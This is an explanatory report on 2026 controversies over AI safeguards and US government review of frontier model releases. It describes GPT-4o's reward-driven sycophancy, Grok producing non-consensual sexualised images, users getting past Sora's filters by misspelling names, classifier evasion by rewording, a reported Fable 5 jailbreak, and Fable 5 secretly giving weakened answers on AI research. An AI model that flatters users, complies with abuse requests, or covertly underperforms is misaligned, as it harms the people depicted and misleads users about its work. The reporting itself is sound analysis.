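| Grok's sexualised images | 2 January 2026: post about "lapses in safeguards" | 14 January: block on editing photos of real people | 12 |
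| GPT-4o's flattery | 27 April 2025: new instructions for the model | 28 April: rollback begins | 1 |
| GPT-4o's removal | 8 August 2025: promise to bring it back | 12 August: back for all paying users | 4 |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | 10 June 2026: apology and promise | 11 June: details of the visible version | 1 |

### Google's pause on Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Users soon found that it drew America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races, and that it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google admitted the inaccuracies on 21 February and promised to fix them "immediately", but the next day it stopped generating any images of people, as Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) reports.

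Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) explained the failure a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, such as historical scenes. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

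Most of the criticism came from the political right. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reported that Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational". House Republicans shared a New York Post story about the images with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* predicted that the subject would come up at a congressional hearing. No official is known to have asked for the pause. Google said it acted because the images were inaccurate. The public outcry is an inferred cause, since Google thanked users for their feedback and acted within days of the complaints.

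Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in late August 2024, about six months later, with a new image model called Imagen 3. The feature was first offered to paying subscribers who used Gemini in English, and Gemini would not generate photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of children. Google said it had improved the technology and its testing. No published test seems to have compared the old and new versions on the same historical prompts, so it is hard to say how much more accurate the images became.

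### OpenAI's new rules for Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing videos. Copyrighted characters could appear in videos unless their owners opted out. Users were not supposed to depict living people without their consent, but they could depict dead celebrities and historical figures.

Videos of famous cartoon characters spread immediately, and Hollywood objected. On 3 October Altman said that copyright owners would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for living people. He said the company was taking feedback from users and rights holders, so feedback is a stated cause of the change. The new approach shifted the work from the studios to OpenAI, because an opt-in rule requires OpenAI to get permission first, whereas under an opt-out rule a studio's characters stay available until the studio finds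 out about the product and objects.

The rules for real people changed more slowly. After users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request on 16 October. It said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should have the final say. Four days later, it issued a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared in Sora videos without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

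The news site 404 Media found that users were getting around Sora's copyright filters by misspelling a character's name or describing the character's appearance, which a filter that looks for the name can miss. The model could still draw the characters because OpenAI had restricted what users could request but had not changed what the model had learned.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters for Sora. Fans were to start making videos with them in early 2026, according to the announcement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. The studios had objected to OpenAI using their characters without consent or payment, so a licence could satisfy them, but it didn't help private people who appeared in someone else's fake videos.

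On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. AP (2026) recalled the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere, but the reported reasons for closing it were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained that Sora used a lot of computing power when every frontier developer was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was moving resources to more profitable investments.

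The events just before the closure also make public pressure an unlikely cause. OpenAI had announced more safety tools for Sora two days earlier, and Disney staff learned of the decision half an hour after meeting OpenAI about a joint project, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. A company planning to close an app because of its harms would have little reason to announce new safety tools or hold such a meeting. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September for the API. Civil-society groups quoted alongside Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, complained that people harmed by the videos still had no redress. Closing the app could not remove videos that users had already copied to other sites.

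### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X, Musk's social network, gave users an easy way to edit photos with xAI's chatbot Grok. Many asked Grok to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and Grok published the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively, including only images of women, and found at least 1.8 million. The Center did not examine users' prompts, so its total doesn't show how many images were edits of real people's photos.

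The first response was a post on Grok's own account, which read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post was weak evidence of what xAI had decided, because the chatbot generates the replies on that account.

#### Two restrictions in a week

On 9 January 2026, the company limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify from their payment details. But subscribers could still digitally undress people, and anyone could use the separate Grok app. Critics accused X of "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

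Governments then took formal action. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did the same on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to X being fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

X announced its second restriction on 14 January. It said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). However, Crowell & Moring pointed out that X limited its ban to "those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

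If X had acted mainly because the images hurt people, it would have had no reason to make the protection depend on local law. Britain's prime minister also told Parliament the same day that X was acting to comply fully with British law. This suggests that legal risk was the main reason for the second restriction, although Musk had called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok, so its most likely causes were public anger and the threat of a block.

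#### Whether the restrictions worked

The three countries lifted their blocks between 21 January and 1 February, after X or xAI promised better safeguards. Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open.

Tests in the following weeks were less encouraging. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January. This result is hard to interpret on its own because sexual images of invented adults are legal in many countries.

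In a Reuters test after X announced its curbs, nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images of people and in some cases warned it that the people did not consent (Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems made by OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

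Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison with rival systems is more informative because it shows that other companies already had safeguards that could stop such requests. X's curbs applied to what Grok posted publicly, while the private chatbot still produced banned images. The restrictions may therefore have reduced the number of humiliating pictures that strangers saw on X without stopping users from making them.

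#### What the investigations produced

Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok chatbot for generating illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that form of generation, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

On 14 October 2026, nine months after opening its investigation of X, Ofcom narrowed it to the company's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts that had not completed an age check could access pornography on X, and X changed its systems at once when Ofcom raised the problem. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had still made no finding on the images that prompted the investigation.

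The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this case was also still pending on 3 December. She examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain why rivals' safeguards worked better.

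The scandal contributed to an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one against X. Her objection is strong for a large platform that already had to manage such risks, but the older law doesn't apply in the same way to a small, standalone nudification app.

### GPT-4o: one outcry against a model and another in its defence

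Two protests over GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in May 2024, pushed the company in opposite directions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users on X and Reddit began writing prompts to draw absurd praise from it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

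#### How user ratings produced a flatterer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to training. The company improves a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this addition helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

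Invented figures can show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody asked for it.

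Expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and a small group of users had liked the update in trials. OpenAI launched it and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when metrics looked good.

OpenAI cited user feedback among the signals that led it to roll back the update, so the outcry was one stated cause of the decision. The earlier version it restored was still sycophantic, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

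#### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes one aim as sparing users from choosing among many models. The change also had a safety benefit, because GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as OpenAI had admitted days earlier.

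Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August it was a default option for all paying users, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI (2026) later attributed the reversal to users' objections, writing that some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

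The protesters were few compared with ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) covers all 1,482 unique public English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. But many unhappy users never posted, and those who did may have been more likely than most users to pay for ChatGPT.

Users who objected had good reasons as well as risky ones. Some relied on GPT-4o for writing, and Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that losing a source of life advice without warning could itself hurt people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports that others described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold". The paper concludes, as its title indicates, that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users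 may have been missing a familiar style more than actual empathy.

OpenAI gave in only partly. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 partway through a chat on "sensitive and emotional topics", according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Subscribers who chose GPT-4o would not always get its answers in the conversations where OpenAI was most worried about the model. In October Altman told users that GPT-4o harmed some people but would stay available to paying adults for the time being.

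#### The retirement in February 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. It gave 15 days' notice, which may not be the "plenty" it had promised. OpenAI said that newer models now had the qualities users missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because only subscribers could use the model and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even 0.1% could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

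OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to the Journal's report in To Vima. They said the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. OpenAI also faced pressure in court, where a California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited those suits with pushing OpenAI to act.

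The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o was riskier than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for more than a year and would account for many of the cases even if it were no worse. OpenAI's own worries and the April episode are stronger evidence.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Most subscribers had moved to newer models, so removing GPT-4o would affect fewer of them, and the lawsuits had made it more expensive to keep. The August protest had delayed the removal by six months. During that time, OpenAI kept selling a model it knew was harming some users, while other users had time to find a replacement.

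### The hidden limits in Fable 5

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was as much about how the company applied a safeguard as about whether the safeguard should exist. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, a paragraph in its 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users who asked about cybersecurity or biology saw a notice when a less capable model was answering, but users who asked about AI research saw no notice that answers were limited. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic.

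Researchers and developers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the approach "anti-science", and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, which would increase its power. Some critics were safety researchers who usually sided with the company.

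By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and show programmers using the API a reason for each refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It did not say the protest prompted the change, but the speed of its response and the close match between the changes and the complaint strongly suggest that it did.

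#### Why visibility had a cost

Anthropic originally reasoned that if users can see when a classifier blocks them, they can reword a request until it gets through. They learn much less from a hidden classifier, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and launch quickly with few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier blocks).

A visible classifier also has to catch reworded versions of dangerous requests, so it has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. ClaudeDevs (2026), Anthropic's account for programmers, warned in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that there would "unfortunately" be more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

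The critics had the better argument about secrecy. A researcher who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may draw a false conclusion or waste days on a bad design, but one who sees a refusal can use another tool. Secrecy also hurts people outside the restricted field, because nobody can be sure whether a poor answer is a mistake or a safeguard. Hidden limits might still be justified for a request that could help cause mass deaths, but Anthropic was already using visible limits for biology.

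But the protest made the safeguard easier to get around, and it left the restriction on AI research in place. Willison thought dropping that restriction entirely would have been much better. Howard's objection about power still applied, since Anthropic gains the same advantage whether it refuses to help competitors openly or secretly.

#### What testers found

Independent tests show how much a broad classifier can block. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable before its launch, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index in place of Fable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. Fable scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the ones Fable refused, but 56% when testers counted each refusal as a failure.

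Most of the refusals testers described involved science or cybersecurity, so these results do not show whether making the AI-research limits visible increased false positives. There was little time to find out, because Anthropic suspended Fable for all users on 13 June after the government's export directive. The new notices were also less visible in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where testers had to search separate log entries to learn that Opus 4.8 had taken over.

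Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had started with a very broad one because refining it first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The hidden limits on AI research had also let the company launch sooner, with fewer blocked requests, but they reduced users' trust.

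## How did the White House gain a say in frontier releases in 2026?

The White House gained influence over frontier releases in 2026 mostly through requests to companies. Officials had no general power to approve AI models, but they asked Anthropic to limit one model to a small group of users and OpenAI to launch another in stages. Both companies complied. In June an executive order established a voluntary procedure for such requests.

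### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before any official is known to have asked it to. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so they could test their own software before attackers did, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. About 50 organisations took part at first. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

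The government wanted Mythos too, despite its dispute with Anthropic, the model's maker. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after they failed to agree on military uses of Claude. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use Mythos. By the end of April, the model was in use at the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends secret government networks.

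Anthropic then planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. In late April the White House told the company it opposed the plan. Officials worried about misuse. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use.

The worry about misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a few unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos. Each new organisation with access adds another chance of a leak. If each had a 1% chance of a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120.

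Anthropic rejected the other objection, about compute. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government. The objection also shows that officials had an interest as customers, unrelated to public safety, in keeping the group small. European companies may have lost out as a result. According to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the European Union was pressing for access for its key firms, and Anthropic wanted to agree but honoured the White House's refusal.

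The restriction lasted about five weeks. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly twice the number the White House had turned down. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credited the expansion to several weeks of work with the government, existing partners and others. The link between the pressure and the delay is inferred, because Anthropic never publicly blamed officials for the delay. Some of the wait might have happened anyway, since each new organisation had to meet security requirements first.

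### The order that Trump would not sign in May

During that dispute, officials were planning something broader. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. As thezvi noted, these tests had so far been for information only, and no model could fail one.

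A draft executive order went further, calling on developers to submit certain frontier models to the government at least 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with the heads of the leading companies beside him. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

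Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Several technology figures had lobbied him and his staff. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called him on the day of the ceremony. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order, and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits all three men with stopping it. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

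OpenAI supported the order, and Anthropic had said it favoured voluntary vetting. Anthropic was already negotiating with officials over Mythos, so it may have preferred a written procedure to a new argument over every model.

Trump signed an order on 2 June after all. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical" to it. The clearest known difference is the review period, which went from at least 90 days to at most 30, though officials may already have shortened it before the cancelled ceremony. The change matters a great deal to frontier developers because a 90-day review could outlast a model's time as its company's best. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available.

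### What the June order allows

The published text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process has three main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
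2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A developer that goes through every step therefore waits twice, and the order doesn't limit the second wait. If OpenAI had given the government a full 30 days and then run a preview as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would have waited 43 days.

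The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though a developer might consider it just as dangerous.

Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to require a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the government used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

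Lawyers thought the order might matter more than this clause suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted the substantial machinery it created. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight, and advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access.

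### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to conversations with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. She described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

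Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Two days later, OpenAI wrote publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Approving each customer would give officials a veto, rather than just a chance to object to names on a list. In practice the difference may have been small, since OpenAI was unlikely to insist on a customer that the White House disliked. Neither statement shows whether officials rejected any customers.

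About 20 partners got access on 26 June. The preview covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna, so customers who wanted only a cheaper model also had to wait.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want such previews to become the norm because they kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. It hoped to work out a repeatable process with the administration for future models.

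Besides the government's request, OpenAI gave its own reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not assembled a complete attack by itself. OpenAI judged the model to be below the "Critical" level in its risk framework, but acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Without the request, OpenAI might still have phased the release, perhaps with more customers or a shorter wait.

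The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, so the wait may have improved the product as well as reassuring officials. Outsiders cannot judge how much safer it became, because OpenAI never published the "many changes" Altman mentioned.

The request divided Trump's allies in the technology industry. Sacks warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quoted venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calling the request "hugely bearish". It explained that investors may value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products. Others worried less about government involvement than about how it worked. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear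 rules but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and others. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

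Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the framework's details. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings, and their accounts differ from the order in several ways.

| Question | June order | August framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
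| Who is in charge? | The NSA director decides which models count | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
| What happens during the 30 days? | The government has access under confidentiality rules | The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on staff use |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The government and the developer choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

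Axios reported that people who had attended the briefings were still unsure what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" meant. A developer may therefore have to ask whether the terms apply to its model.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch. This makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but problems found that late are expensive to fix. The limits on staff use would also be a heavy burden on a company if they stopped its researchers from working with their best model for a month. But as Nolan pointed out, many earlier proposals for AI oversight overlook what companies do with unreleased models, such as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and these limits address that gap.

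The framework leaves out open models. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since developers cannot recall these models after release, which makes an early check especially useful. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to The Daily Signal. A voluntary American process would still do little about the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

#### Which later models went through it

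The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard to tell how officials have applied it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House briefing (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). That left just enough time for a full review, but the dates alone do not show that one took place.

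Google also limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in the autumn. Both companies cited safety. Staged releases are now so common that releasing a model to a small group first no longer suggests that the government requested it. Officials may also have less need to make such requests if companies already expect them.

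Government testing can be more transparent than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. Readers can see from these sections what a government body examined, which they cannot do when a review follows an unpublished framework.

At the end of September the administration added another voluntary arrangement. After a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The list of signatories is the clearest public record of which companies are cooperating with the White House on safety, but a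 company that signed has not necessarily submitted a model for review.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the pressure extended to unreleased research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

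The companies responded on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The restricted access partly matches the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted. But a company that had found such weaknesses would have good reason to guard the details without being asked, and these companies had reported theirs to the government themselves. Only timing connects the NSA's request with the new measures. The companies could also have paused some of the work without announcing it.

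Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay within one country or a few companies. If others are close to the same results, a pause would mostly delay the people trying to fix the weaknesses.

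### Is informal review a good idea?

The best argument for informal review is its speed. The White House objected to the expansion of Mythos about three weeks after Anthropic announced the model, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI under civilian leadership, had still not become law in August. Officials can also drop a request as easily as they make it, as they seem to have done with Mythos after five weeks.

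Officials may also have evidence that they cannot publish, such as intelligence about which networks foreign hackers are targeting. Keeping a benchmark secret also makes it harder for companies to train a model to do well on it. Siméon Campos, who runs an AI start-up, warned Axios that companies might "game" the tests to escape regulation.

These arguments justify secrecy about the tests, but not about the rest of the process. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, though a White House official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Publishing who decides, how long they have and how a company can contest the result would not help a hacker or slow a review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued in a post quoted by Nolan that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook,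 it doesn't work".

Unclear criteria also affect companies that want to cooperate. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had already described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

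Critics also expect informal review to favour insiders. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, thought the Mythos decision itself did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because arbitrary decisions benefit people with connections and can be worse than formal regulation. There is some evidence for this. Three large companies commented on the draft framework, while smaller ones did not know what was in it. Some makers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

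So far, though, insiders have mainly gained information. They have not obviously received gentler treatment, since Anthropic commented on the draft less than two months after the government acted against two of its models. Developers with less advanced systems will probably avoid the review, which could help them catch up.

A delay may harm the people it is meant to protect. By early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 25 per organisation per week. If the 70 organisations that the White House turned away had worked at the same rate, they would have found almost 9,000 more during the five-week delay. This estimate is probably too high, because the first partners included some of the world's largest software companies. Even without the delay, many of the flaws might have gone unrepaired for weeks, since Anthropic reported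 that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

Whether the delay was worth it depends on how soon attackers get similar tools. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Axios reported in June that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If those evaluations are right, withholding American models from defenders takes away much of their head start while denying attackers little.

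## What did the withdrawal of Fable 5 change?

The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 was the export controls it imposed on 12 June, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market. The government lifted them on 30 June. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). Anthropic also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks and made four promises to the government. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could already do what the jailbreak had unlocked. If those tests are right, the classifier added little safety, and any larger gain has to come from the scale and the promises.

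### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and would pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said that its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

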